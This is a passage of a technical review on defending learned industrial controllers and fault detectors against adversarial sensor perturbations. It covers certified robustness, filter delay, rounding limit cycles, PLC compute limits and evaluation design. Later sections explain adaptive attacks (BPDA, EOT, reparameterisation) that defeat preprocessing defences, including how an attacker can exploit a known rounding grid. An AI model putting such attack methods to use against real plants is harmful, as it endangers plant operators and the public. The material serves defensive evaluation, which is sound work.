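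When a controller outputs a number, such as a valve position or temperature setpoint, the plant can run it on many noisy copies of its input and use the median output instead of a majority vote. The percentile argument still works. Suppose the median valve position is 40%, with 16% of the outputs below 37% and 16% above 43%. An attack of length σ can then move the median no lower than 37% and no higher than 43%. For an attack of length 0.58, the radius from the industrial example, the limits would be the 1st and 99th percentiles of the outputs. As with the vote, a finite sample only estimates these percentiles, so the certified limits have to be slightly wider.

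Averaging the outputs instead gives a weaker guarantee unless more is known about them. If the valve can move anywhere between 0% and 100%, the general bound allows an attack of length σ to shift the average by up to 38 percentage points. In both cases, the certificate only limits the change in a single command, so engineers still have to work out how a sequence of slightly wrong commands would affect the process.

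### Certified controllers in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to train controllers that obtain better certificates. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) argue that training with added noise is not enough because it does not directly enlarge the certified radius. They observe that certified reward is well below the reward the same controller achieves without noise, and that it drops quickly to zero as the radius grows.

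Wang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that favours a larger certified radius at each step. Because this can distort the controller's estimates of future reward, they first train an ordinary reference network and make the certified one imitate its choices. In the best case, they report twice the certified reward of earlier methods. This is the largest improvement reported in these studies, but it applies only to controllers with a fixed list of actions.

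Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, added a penalty for variation in the reward to the training goal, with a parameter that sets how strongly the controllers avoid risk. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified lower bound, especially for larger perturbations, but too much made the controllers overcautious and lowered the bound again. This happened in two standard control simulations and in a simplified maintenance problem, the closest of these tests to industrial practice.

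In the maintenance problem, a machine wears from condition 0 to 10. Preventive repair costs 2, and repair after the machine reaches the worst condition costs 5. The best strategy is to repair once wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers that threshold, so a falsified wear reading is less likely to delay a necessary repair, but the plant sometimes repairs machines too early.

Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. They make this assumption to keep the calculation tractable, whereas Kumar and colleagues had proved for their own bound that an attacker gains nothing by spreading the perturbation budget over time. Li and colleagues' proof therefore does not directly cover an intruder who keeps falsifying a wear sensor from one inspection to the next.

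## What preprocessing costs a control loop

Studies usually measure the harm a preprocessing defence does to performance as a loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs, scoring each input separately. This suits a fault diagnoser, whose mistakes do not directly change the process, but a controller's mistakes affect its later inputs. If preprocessing makes a tank level look 5 mm too low, the controller lets in more water, and the next reading comes from a fuller tank.

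A random error in one reading causes a small wrong move, which feedback starts to correct at the next reading. Delays and persistent offsets do more harm, but accuracy on clean data doesn't measure either. The accuracy losses on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, 8 points for 32-level rounding and 13 for the autoencoder, therefore give little idea of how either defence would affect a controller.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how errors carry forward in simulations where learned controllers move robot arms and other mechanisms using camera images. On four tasks, they altered the same number of images in either the first or the second half of each run. All four controllers did worse when the attack came first. With one type of attack, the most robust controller scored 0.76 out of 1 after early attacks and 0.83 after late ones. The controllers also remember earlier images,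 so the controlled process accounts for only part of this effect.

The same benchmark scores a defence by the share of lost performance it restores:

recovery = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

Each term in the formula is the reward from a complete run. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means preprocessing made the attacked controller worse, as can happen in tasks such as pole balancing that depend on fine detail. Without an attack, the "clean" and "attacked" rewards are equal, so the formula divides by zero and cannot measure how much the defence reduces the reward in normal operation, which is nearly all of a plant's running time.

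### Filter delay and phase margin

The readings in a moving average of N samples are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 samples old, so their average age is

(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) / N = (N − 1)/2

If a reading rises steadily, the filter outputs the reading from (N − 1)/2 samples earlier, where N is the number of samples in its window. It delays a slow oscillation by the same amount and slightly reduces its amplitude. With nine samples taken 100 ms apart, the delay is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 seconds.

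Whether a loop can tolerate this delay depends on its speed. Feedback works by opposing each deviation. If the correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the deviation and sustains the oscillation. Engineers measure how close a loop is to this point at its crossover frequency, where an oscillation that travels once around the loop returns at its original size. *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers* (2015) gives the standard definition:

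phase margin = 180° + phase of the open loop at crossover

The open loop is the full path through the controller, process and sensor, and its phase is negative because each part adds lag. A phase margin of 60° means the loop can take another 60° of lag before it becomes unstable. Engineers commonly aim for a margin of 45° to 60°.

A delay of D seconds adds ωD radians of lag, or about 57.3 · ωD degrees, at a frequency of ω radians per second. The table uses this formula for the moving averages and gives the exact lag for the exponential filters from the earlier example, with λ = 0.3. All use samples 100 ms apart.

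| Filter | Delay of a slow signal | Phase lost at 0.5 rad/s | Phase lost at 2 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3 | 0.10 s | 3° | 11° |
| Exponential | 0.23 s | 7° | 24° |
| Average of 9 | 0.40 s | 11° | 46° |
| Exponential applied twice | 0.47 s | 13° | 48° |

A loop with a crossover at 0.5 rad/s and a phase margin of 60° keeps about 49° after a nine-sample average, which is usually acceptable. If the crossover were at 2 rad/s, the loop would keep only about 14° and oscillate for a long time after every disturbance. With an initial margin of 45°, it would have almost none left. The average also weakens the signal by 13% at 2 rad/s, which lowers the crossover and restores a few degrees of phase margin.

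Large tanks, furnaces and distillation columns often have crossover frequencies at or below 0.01 rad/s, where a delay of 0.4 seconds reduces the phase margin by about a quarter of a degree. Many flow and pressure loops can tolerate a loss of 11° if they start with a comfortable margin. Motor drives, robot joints and other fast mechanisms usually cannot tolerate a loss of 46°. In *Development of Embedded Speed Control System for DC Servo Motor* (2019), the phase margin of a motor's speed loop shrank as the delay grew from 0.04 seconds and was negative at 2 seconds.

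The delay from averaging depends on the sampling interval as much as on the number of samples. If a controller acted on Tennessee Eastman readings taken every three minutes, a nine-sample average would delay them by 12 minutes. Lowering the controller's gain lowers the crossover frequency and restores some stability margin, but it also slows the response. An unstable process limits how far engineers can lower the gain, because the controller has to react faster than the process runs away. The Tennessee Eastman process is unstable, according to *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020).

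A delay can also reverse the effect of feedback. *Feedback Cooling of an Insulating High-Q Diamagnetically Levitated Plate* (2023) describes using feedback to damp a plate's vibration. The filter combined 1,001 samples taken at 1,250 per second, with weights symmetrical about the middle, so the delay was again 0.4 seconds, or about eight vibration periods. The researchers added a further delay to bring the feedback back into step. In their model, the feedback either damps or strengthens the vibration, depending on the delay.

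*A many-channel FPGA control system* (2023) gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on loop speed. If a loop has a phase margin of 90° before any delay, a delay of D seconds uses up that margin at 1/(4D) Hz. The system's 155-nanosecond delay therefore limits it to 1.6 MHz. By the same rule, a 0.4-second filter limits a loop to about 0.6 Hz, and a usable loop has to be slower than that.

In a guide for automation engineers, Hrankowsky, Alford and Rhinehart (2018) recommend that a filter's time constant be at most a fifth of the main time constant of the process. An exponential filter that reduces noise as much as a nine-sample average has λ = 0.2 and, at this sampling rate, a time constant of 0.45 seconds. By their rule, this filter suits processes with a time constant of at least 2.2 seconds.

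A median filter adds the same delay when a reading moves steadily in one direction, because the median of nine samples is then the fifth-newest, which is 0.4 seconds old. Rounding and voting between sensors add no delay beyond computing time.

In *Direct Digital Design of Loop-Shaping Filters for Sampled Control Systems* (2014), averaging the measurements less increased the stability margins and allowed faster responses, but it also let through more noise and made steady operation less accurate. *A numerical approach to the co-design of PID controllers and low-pass filters* (2026) found that choosing the filter and the controller settings together can greatly increase a loop's delay margin, the extra delay it can tolerate. This is a reason not to add a filter to a controller that engineers have already tuned. For a learned controller, the equivalent is retraining with the filter in place,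 which then requires validating the controller again.

Phase margin strictly applies to linear loops, and most learned controllers are nonlinear. Engineers can still measure the delay margin directly by increasing the delay in a simulator until the process starts to oscillate. In a linear loop, the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency. A 60° phase margin therefore gives a delay margin of 2.1 seconds at a crossover frequency of 0.5 rad/s and 0.5 seconds at 2 rad/s. A learned controller's delay margin will vary with the operating point, so one test is not enough.

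### Rounding inside the loop

Control theorists have long studied rounding in feedback under the name quantised control. *Quantized control via locational optimization* treats rounding as a measurement error and requires the control law to tolerate errors of that size. Conventional controllers can be designed to meet this condition, but a learned controller trained on exact readings may not meet it.

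The following example of what can go wrong is not from the cited papers. An unmeasured inflow raises the level in a tank by 0.5 mm at every step, and the controller drains 0.2 times the measured height above the target. The level starts at the target, both with and without the defence. With exact readings, it settles 2.5 mm too high, where the controller drains exactly 0.5 mm per step. The defence rounds each reading to the nearest 10 mm, with 5 mm rounding up, which is slightly finer than the 12.5 mm cells of the earlier 32-level example.

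| Step | Height above target with exact readings (mm) | Height above target with rounding (mm) | Rounded reading (mm) | Amount drained with rounding (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10 | 2 |

Rounding raises the average error from 2.5 to 4.25 mm. It also creates a limit cycle, an oscillation that the loop sustains by itself. The drain valve opens at every fourth step, or 21,600 times a day if each step takes a second. The level error may be harmless in a large tank, but opening this often will wear the valve.

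Integral action, which corrects for the accumulated error, would normally remove the offset. With rounding, it adds nothing while the rounded error is zero. *Switched control for quantized feedback systems* (2017) gives a numerical example with a grid step of 1. A constant disturbance increases the true error until it passes 0.5. The controller then pushes the error past zero, and the rounded error keeps switching between −1 and 1.

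Control engineers usually reduce rounding error by using a finer grid. *Min-Max Design of Feedback Quantizers for Netorwked Control Systems* (2017) notes that the errors of ordinary rounding are negligible only with enough bits. A defence needs a coarse grid, because a fine one removes little of an attack. A 12-bit sensor input has 4,096 levels, 128 times as many as the 32 chosen for the benchmark.

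The same paper describes error feedback, which filters the part lost in rounding and adds it back to later readings, so that the output can be right on average even when the grid is coarse. This would help a controller but weaken the defence. Ordinary rounding removes a small malicious offset on a steady reading in the middle of a cell, whereas error feedback would let the offset build up from one reading to the next and reach the controller on average.

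### Fault signals lost in filtering

A filter that removes malicious spikes can also remove genuine ones, such as a brief pressure surge or the jerk of a sticking valve. Hrankowsky and colleagues warn that filtering can hide real problems and make a spike look smaller and longer than it was. They recommend little or no filtering of signals that feed alarms, and say it can be worthwhile to keep both raw and filtered values.

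Alarm engineers measure this loss by detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm, and by the missed-alarm rate, the share of faulty samples that raise no alarm. When faults are brief, the share of them that never raises an alarm is more informative. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, treat alarm design as a compromise between detection delay, missed alarms and false alarms. A comparison of two alarms is therefore fair only at the same false-alarm rate.

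Suppose a reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm with a limit of 3 on the raw reading goes off falsely on 0.13% of fault-free samples. Averaging nine readings cuts the noise to a third, so an alarm on the average has the same false-alarm rate with a limit of 1. The table shows how the two alarms respond to three faults.

| Fault | Alarm on raw readings | Alarm on the average of 9 |
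|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift of 2 | Sounds on 16% of samples, for the first time after 6.3 samples on average | More likely than not to sound by the fifth sample, and 99.9% likely once the window is full |
| Lasting shift of 6 | 99.9% likely to sound on the first sample | 16% likely to sound on the first sample, 84% on the second |
| Jump of 4 for one sample | 84% likely to sound | Less than 5% likely to sound at each of the nine steps that include the jump |

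Filtering helps detect small, lasting faults, barely delays the alarm for large ones, and hides most brief ones. A nine-sample median filter would hide the brief jump even more thoroughly. The choice of filter therefore depends on which faults are most important to detect.

To test a preprocessing defence, engineers can add faults of different sizes and durations to recorded or simulated data and run the model with and without the defence. They need to adjust the alarm limits so that both versions have the same false-alarm rate before comparing detection delays and missed faults. Faults about as large as the attack budget deserve the most attention because the defence is most likely to erase them.

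An accuracy figure cannot replace a test of delay because it doesn't measure how quickly a detector responds to an attack. *ICSML* (Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos, 2022) describes a neural network running on a PLC connected to a simulated desalination plant. The network used the last 20 seconds of readings and classified about 94% of windows correctly, but it took 5 seconds to detect an attack on the plant's actuators. More gradual attacks sometimes took longer to detect. A filter in front of the network would probably have added to this delay.

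A plant can keep preprocessing from delaying or suppressing alarms by sending raw readings to the alarms and preprocessed readings only to the learned model. Operators then see a brief fault immediately, but the learned controller still reacts to it late or not at all.

### Computing time and memory on plant hardware

In each scan cycle, a PLC takes a snapshot of all its inputs, runs its program on that snapshot and then updates its outputs. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) gives typical cycle times of 1 to 100 ms, and Doumanidis and colleagues mention slow petrochemical processes with cycles of about a second. An input change just after the snapshot isn't read until the next one, so it can take almost two cycles to affect the outputs even if preprocessing takes no time.

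Simple filters need little time but some memory. A nine-sample average or median of 52 sensors stores 468 numbers, or about 1.9 KB at four bytes each, while an exponential filter needs about 0.2 KB. The smallest PLC that Doumanidis and colleagues list has 2 KB of memory, so the average or median would nearly fill it. The other PLCs in their list have between 8 KB and 16 GB.

Neural networks take longer. On a WAGO PFC100, a PLC with a 600 MHz processor, Doumanidis and colleagues found that each extra layer of 64 neurons added about 1.1 ms. A layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs needed 52 ms for its multiplications alone. At that rate, a small autoencoder that compresses 52 readings to 10 numbers would take about 0.14 ms plus overheads. One that compresses a full window of 1,664 values to 100 numbers would take about 43 ms and 1.3 MB of memory. The larger one would fit into a 100 ms cycle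 on this PLC, but not into a 10 ms cycle or a PLC with 150 KB of memory. These estimates are probably too high, because the measuring tool roughly doubled the running time.

More recent measurements on a Siemens S7-1516 are similar. In *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups*, Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues (2026) ran a network with only three hidden neurons on 100 examples in 2.2 to 3.1 ms, depending on the code. Multiplying two 72-by-72 matrices took 340 ms with plain code and 91 ms after optimisation. If a program exceeds the maximum cycle time, this PLC stops all its tasks. A single slow preprocessing step could therefore shut down the control program, even if the average time is well within the limit.

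Splitting the calculation over several cycles avoids the stop but adds delay. Doumanidis and colleagues ran an image-recognition network this way on a small development computer with a 90 ms cycle, and each result took 1.17 seconds, or 13 cycles. In a control loop, that delay alone would reduce the phase margin by 34° at 0.5 rad/s. Randomised smoothing needs at least a hundred runs for each decision, so it is even less feasible on this hardware.

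Industrial PCs are much faster. Mühlbauer, in *Real-time ML in control technology*, reports response times below 100 microseconds for small networks on equipment from the automation company Beckhoff, although this appears to be Beckhoff's own figure. For larger models, Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Machine Learning offers further inference engine* (2021) describes a server that runs outside hard real time, which means it does not guarantee an answer by a fixed deadline. A controller that uses this server needs a rule for late answers, such as holding the last valve position for a limited time.

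### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation needs results from complete closed-loop runs, and these five quantities cover the main costs.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Tracking error | Typical and largest difference between the setpoint and the true process value |
| Constraint violations | Number, duration and size of excursions beyond each operating limit |
| Settling time | Time after a disturbance or setpoint change until the value stays within a stated band |
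| Energy or yield | Steam, power or raw material per tonne of product, with total valve movement as a sign of wear |
| Worst-case latency | Longest time from a change at the sensor to the resulting command, measured on the plant's own hardware |

The first three have to use the true process value, taken from the simulator or an independent instrument, because smoothing can hide swings in the process and rounding can hide an error completely. In the rounding example, three out of four readings showed the level exactly on target although it was always at least 3.5 mm too high. If the permitted band is narrower than the limit cycle, the process never settles, and the report should state this instead of giving a settling time.

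A single combined score can hide a dangerous result. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (2022) found that tiny changes to electricity-demand data could raise a controller's operating cost by 8,500% on average. It also notes that an attacker may target the controller's constraints instead, without necessarily raising the cost. A preprocessing defence could do similar hidden harm, for example by leaving average steam use unchanged while letting the pressure exceed its limit more often.

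Energy and yield should be listed separately because the gains from learned control can be small. A defence that raised steam use by about 6% would cancel the average saving in Evonik's distillation process.

Engineers need at least four sets of runs, covering each combination of defence on or off and attack present or absent. Comparing the two sets without an attack shows how much the defence degrades everyday control, which the recovery score leaves out. These two sets should include disturbances, setpoint changes and genuine faults, because a filter's delay hardly shows while the process is steady. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) observes that methods for certifying predictions had developed separately from the control systems that use them, so good results for the model alone cannot replace these runs.

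Doumanidis and colleagues recorded 6,000 cycles, or 10 minutes, of the simulated desalination plant with and without their detector running on a real PLC. The average output was 19.18 tonnes per minute in both cases, with almost the same variation. Their network only monitored the process, so the comparison mainly shows that its computing load did not disturb the existing controller. A preprocessing defence that changes a controller's inputs would need the same comparison over longer runs, with disturbances large enough that the controller has to correct for them.

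## Attacks designed with the defence in mind

How much protection preprocessing gives depends on what the attacker knows. An attack computed on the model f alone tests the defence only against an attacker who is unaware of the preprocessing step T, whereas an adaptive attack takes T into account.

An attack can fail because no perturbation within the budget is harmful, or because the search missed one that is. Only the first case is real protection, but gradient masking can cause the second and produce the same reported results.

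### How rounding protects some readings and hides others

In the earlier tank example, with rounding cells 12.5 mm wide, suppose the attacker may change the level reading by up to 5 mm. If the true reading is 6 mm above the bottom of its cell, rounding removes every permitted change, so knowing about the rounding doesn't help the attacker.

If the reading is 10 mm above the bottom, raising it by 3 mm moves it into the next cell. An ordinary gradient attack misses this change because it only measures the effect of much smaller ones.

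In symbols, let u = T(x) be the rounded input. The slope of the loss J with respect to reading i is

∂J/∂xᵢ = T′(xᵢ) · ∂J/∂uᵢ

The first factor comes from the rounding and is zero everywhere except at the cell boundaries, where it is undefined. The second factor comes from the model and is usually not zero. It still contains the information the attacker needs, but away from the boundaries it is multiplied by zero.

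### Recovering the gradient

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to attack defences that hide gradients. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, report that these methods fooled many existing defences and reduced the accuracy of some to 0%. Two of the methods are now standard in testing, and the 2026 preprocessing studies discussed in this section use both.

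Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful slope. The attacker uses the real T in the forward calculation, so the model's output is the same as in operation, but replaces T with a smooth substitute s in the backward calculation, which produces the gradient. For rounding, s(x) = x works well because T never moves a reading by more than half a cell. The factor T′ then becomes 1, and the attacker gets the model's own slope at the rounded input. In the tank example, if this slope is positive, the attacker raises the reading by 5 mm, which takes it into the next cell.

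An attacker who also knows the grid can change only the readings that are close to a cell boundary. If readings are spread evenly within their 12.5 mm cells, 40% of them lie within 5 mm of the boundary the attacker wants to cross. Pushing these across takes 2.5 mm on average and changes each rounded value by 12.5 mm. Averaged over all readings, the attacker's change is 1 mm and the change to the model's input is 5 mm. Without rounding, the attacker would have to move every reading by 5 mm to change the input as much. For a model that roughly adds up its inputs, an informed attacker therefore gets the same effect from a fifth of the total change.

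Other transformations need different substitutes. A median filter has a slope only for the middle reading, which gives the attacker no reason to change its neighbours. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers, treated median filters and JPEG compression as leaving the image unchanged in the backward calculation. An ordinary autoencoder needs no substitute because its slopes are available, as they were in the attack that defeated MagNet.

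When a transformation T searches for the nearest natural-looking input, its gradients can be close to zero or extremely large. Xiao and Zheng describe a third method for attacking such transformations, called reparameterisation. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing h so that T leaves every h(z) almost unchanged, and then searches over z. In a plant, the attacker would search only among sets of readings that already look normal, such as a false level reading with flow readings that account for it.

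Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If T adds fresh noise each time, a gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker therefore draws n versions of the transformation, t₁ to tₙ, and averages their gradients:

g = (1/n) · (∇ₓ J(f(t₁(x)), y) + … + ∇ₓ J(f(tₙ(x)), y))

Suppose the slope for one reading averages 0.2 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, the average of eight draws 83%, and the average of 64 draws 99.6%. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute all the draws offline. EOT also works against randomised smoothing, but only beyond the certified radius.

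Xiao and Zheng proposed a defence meant to withstand these methods. Their preprocessing step runs an attack on a second, simpler network and passes the heavily altered image to the main classifier, which they had trained on such images. BPDA still worked when this step used one or two iterations, but it found hardly any adversarial images with more than four, because its approximation errors build up with each iteration. This shows only that BPDA in that form failed, and a different attack might still succeed. Every defence needs an adaptive attack built around how it works, as Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020, so routinely running BPDA and EOT is only a start.

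### Signs of masking in the Tennessee Eastman results

Some checks on an attack need no new experiment. An attacker with full access to a model can always use a perturbation computed on a substitute, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer attack. A larger budget includes everything a smaller one allows, so accuracy should not rise with the budget. An optimised perturbation should do more damage than random noise, and many small steps should do at least as much as one large step. If the results break one of these rules, the attack missed more damaging perturbations.

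The fault-diagnosis benchmark of Pozdnyakov and colleagues allows this comparison because it tests every defence against six attacks. The table gives the TCN's accuracy at the largest budget, 0.30 standard deviations.

| Defence | Random noise | Transfer | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
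| Defensive distillation | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 32-level rounding | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 256 levels with adversarial training | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

In the first two rows, as expected, every white-box attack does at least as much damage as the transfer attack, and random noise does the least. After adversarial training, all six results are within four points of each other.

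Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe defensive distillation as a gradient-masking technique, and its results fit that description. It seems almost perfect against FGSM, with an accuracy of 0.87, but random noise of the same size lowers accuracy to 0.42 and the transfer attack lowers it to 0.26.

Rounding shows the same pattern with different attacks. DeepFool leaves accuracy at 0.81, close to the clean value of 0.82, and this hardly changes from the smallest budget to the largest. Carlini–Wagner lowers accuracy to 0.71. But the transfer attack, computed on a different network without the TCN's gradients, lowers it to 0.37, and random noise lowers it to 0.45. Harmful perturbations therefore exist within the budget, but DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner did not find them.

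Both attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so their results have two possible explanations. If the attacks ran on the rounded network, its zero gradients may have given them no direction to follow, which would be gradient masking. If they ran on the network without rounding, they would have stopped just past the decision boundary, and rounding afterwards would often have undone the small change. In that case, the figures apply to an attacker unaware of the defence. Pozdnyakov and colleagues do not say how gradients passed the rounding step. FGSM lowered accuracy to 0.29, so it must have used gradients that did not come from the true derivative of the rounding.

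Under either explanation, 0.81 does not measure the rounded network's robustness. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack leaves, so at this budget it is at most 0.29. At small budgets, the transfer attack was the strongest of the six, leaving an accuracy of 0.70 at a budget of 0.03 and 0.54 at 0.06, compared with 0.77 and 0.59 under FGSM. Rounding still helps at 0.03, since the strongest attack on the undefended TCN left only 0.47, but it helps less than the FGSM results alone suggest.

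The autoencoder results need the same correction. At a budget of 0.30, the transfer attack was the strongest on all three networks, leaving accuracy between 0.51 and 0.53. On the recurrent network, PGD left accuracy at 0.74, about the same as random noise (0.73), although it had cut the undefended network's accuracy to 0.14. An autoencoder with linear layers doesn't block gradients the way rounding does, so PGD probably ran without the autoencoder or with unsuitable settings. The autoencoder's high scores against PGD are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who optimises through it.

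Adversarial training on rounded data also looks doubtful for the multilayer perceptron. Accuracy under FGSM rose slightly with the perturbation budget, from 0.82 at 0.03 to 0.84 at 0.30. At 0.30, however, random noise lowered accuracy to 0.62 and PGD lowered it to 0.44. The network had trained on FGSM examples and had probably learned to counter FGSM's particular step.

These signs are a reason to investigate masking but do not prove it. The undefended multilayer perceptron also breaks the first rule, since at a budget of 0.30 the transfer attack reduced its accuracy to 0.31, while FGSM and PGD reduced it only to 0.46. Poor attack settings or a very confident network can produce the same pattern without any defence. Single entries can also mislead. Under PGD, the accuracy of the perceptron with rounding is 0.53 at a budget of 0.09, 0.74 at 0.12 and 0.38 at 0.15, and the middle figure is probably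 a misprint.

To settle the question, the study would have needed to state how each attack handled the preprocessing. It would also have needed to run PGD from several random starts, with BPDA through the rounding and ordinary gradients through the autoencoder, and to use budgets large enough to bring accuracy close to zero. With no limit, an attacker can replace the whole window with a recording of a different fault, so an attack that still fails at a very large budget isn't working. The study could also have counted a window as correct only if the network withstood all six attacks on it. The networks are small, so all of this would have taken little compute.

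### Preprocessing for controllers that use camera images

*ARB4WM*, the June 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes adaptive attacks from the start and tests four controllers from the Dreamer family. Each controller learns a model of how its surroundings change and trains partly on sequences generated by that model. The controllers work from camera images on 20 simulated tasks. Half are robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, and half are balance and movement tasks, such as keeping a pole upright.

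Without a defence, optimised perturbations did far more damage than random ones. On the balance and movement tasks, the most robust controller scored 0.82 under random perturbations and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five optimised attacks. A score of 1 would mean the maximum reward at every budget tested.

The five attacks have different goals, which matters for designing an adaptive test. One pushes the controller's actions away from what they would have been, another makes the controller less certain which action to take, and a third lowers its estimate of how well things are going. The last two disturb its internal model. Across 80 combinations of controller and task, lowering the estimate was the most damaging attack in 32 and increasing uncertainty was the most damaging in 28. The direct attack on the actions, the obvious choice for an engineer worried about valve positions, was the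 most damaging in only 12. A defence tested only against that attack could therefore look safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, median filtering and added noise on eight of the tasks, first against attackers who ignored the defence and then against attackers who used BPDA and EOT to allow for it. They scored each defence by the recovery measure from the previous section, the share of lost reward that the defence restores. The difference between the two tests is the adaptive gap:

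gap = average recovery against unaware attackers − average recovery against adaptive attackers

JPEG compression and median filtering restored the most against attackers unaware of the defence, though recovery was incomplete. They also lost more of their benefit than noise did once the attacker allowed for them. This fits the fact that both apply a fixed transformation, which an attacker can model.

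Added noise had only a small gap between its recovery against unaware attackers and its recovery against adaptive ones, because it had little benefit to lose. Its recovery was sometimes negative. The gap alone is therefore misleading, and the figure to compare is recovery under the adaptive attack. In a hypothetical example, one defence recovers 0.60 against unaware attackers and 0.20 against adaptive ones, while another recovers 0.05 and then nothing. The first defence is better, even though its gap is 0.40 and the second's is only 0.05.

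Average recovery varied widely by task, and was highest for sliding a plate across a table and lowest for balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plate, table and goal remain recognisable after smoothing, whereas the thin pole blurs, and that balancing leaves little room for error or delay. Preprocessing will probably also work better in industrial plants where several measurements carry the same information and the process is slow.

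The adaptive attacks in this benchmark were fairly mild. The iterated version took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so it could reach the limit only if it never changed direction. More steps or several random starts might have reduced recovery further.

### Twelve defences against one adaptive attack

*GateDrain*, published in September 2026, tests defences more harshly, but on an easier target. In the system it attacks, a small image classifier on a local device classifies an image itself if its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends it to a larger model in the cloud. The attack lowers the small model's confidence so that nearly every image goes to the cloud, which slows the shared service for everyone. The system is not an industrial controller, but the defences tested include several discussed here.

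Gu and colleagues tested twelve preprocessing settings on 1,000 images: three strengths each of JPEG compression, rounding and added noise, plus median filtering, random resizing, and rounding combined with a median filter. Without an attack or a defence, 46.3% of images went to the cloud. The attack raised this to 99.9%.

Strong JPEG compression, the best setting, reduced the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6% when the attacker ignored the preprocessing. When the attacker accounted for it, using BPDA for the fixed transformations and EOT with eight draws per step for the random ones, at least 99.8% of images went to the cloud under every setting. Repeating the adaptive attacks with two other random seeds changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points.

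Without an attack, no preprocessing setting improved accuracy. The strongest settings lowered the small model's accuracy from 73.1% by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points.

The result is clear for the perturbation budget tested, 8/255 of the brightness range, but that budget was large. Without a defence, the attack diverted nearly every image at 0.5/255, a sixteenth of that size. A defence that forced the attacker to use ten times the perturbation would have counted as a complete failure in this test. Gu and colleagues varied the budget only for the undefended system, so the study cannot show whether preprocessing made the attack any harder.

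### Secrecy, cost and physical limits

Defenders can object that these tests assume an attacker who has stolen the model, the preprocessing code and perhaps the random settings, when a real intruder may have none of these. Gu and colleagues measured how much this access matters for the undefended classifier.

| What the attacker uses | Images sent to the cloud | Images diverted, of those first answered locally |
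|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Only the choice between local and cloud, observed up to 31 times per image | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| One perturbation for all images, learned in advance | 78.8% | 67.2% |
| A substitute model | 69.4% | 49.9% |

Keeping the model secret halved the success rate of an attacker who had only a substitute model, but the attack still worked on half the images. The second row also shows how information can leak. The cloud model took 27.4 ms per image and the local one 1.3 ms, so anyone who can time the answers could probably tell which model had processed an image. Gu and colleagues did not test this over a real network.

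Perturbations also transferred well between learned controllers. On a simulated task in which an arm reaches for a target, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on one of four Dreamer-type controllers and applied them to the other three. Averaged over the tested budgets, the reward of the attacked controllers fell to about a quarter of the maximum with the best source controller and to about 45% with the worst. The four controllers share a design, which favours the attacker, and a plant's controller might differ more from any substitute.

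Erba and colleagues' concealment attack, tested on industrial data, is stronger evidence against relying on secrecy. Their black-box attacker knew only that the detector used deep learning. Keeping the detector's other details secret gave little protection, because the attacker needed information about the process, which it took from intercepted traffic.

Keeping T secret offers even less protection. The number of sensible grids and filter lengths is limited, so an attacker who is unsure which one a plant uses can treat the choice as random and average over the candidates, as in EOT. A leaked rounding grid may also take longer to replace than a stolen password, which a plant can change within minutes, because the model may need to be retrained and revalidated.

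The argument that these defences force an attacker to make larger changes is better supported. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the transfer attack reduced the accuracy of the undefended networks to between 0.52 and 0.54 at a budget of 0.03. With the autoencoder, the attack needed a budget of about 0.30, ten times as large, to do as much damage to all three networks. With rounding to 32 levels, it needed two to three times the original budget. On the example tank, an attacker would have to falsify the level by 15 mm to defeat the autoencoder, compared with 1.5 mm for an undefended network.

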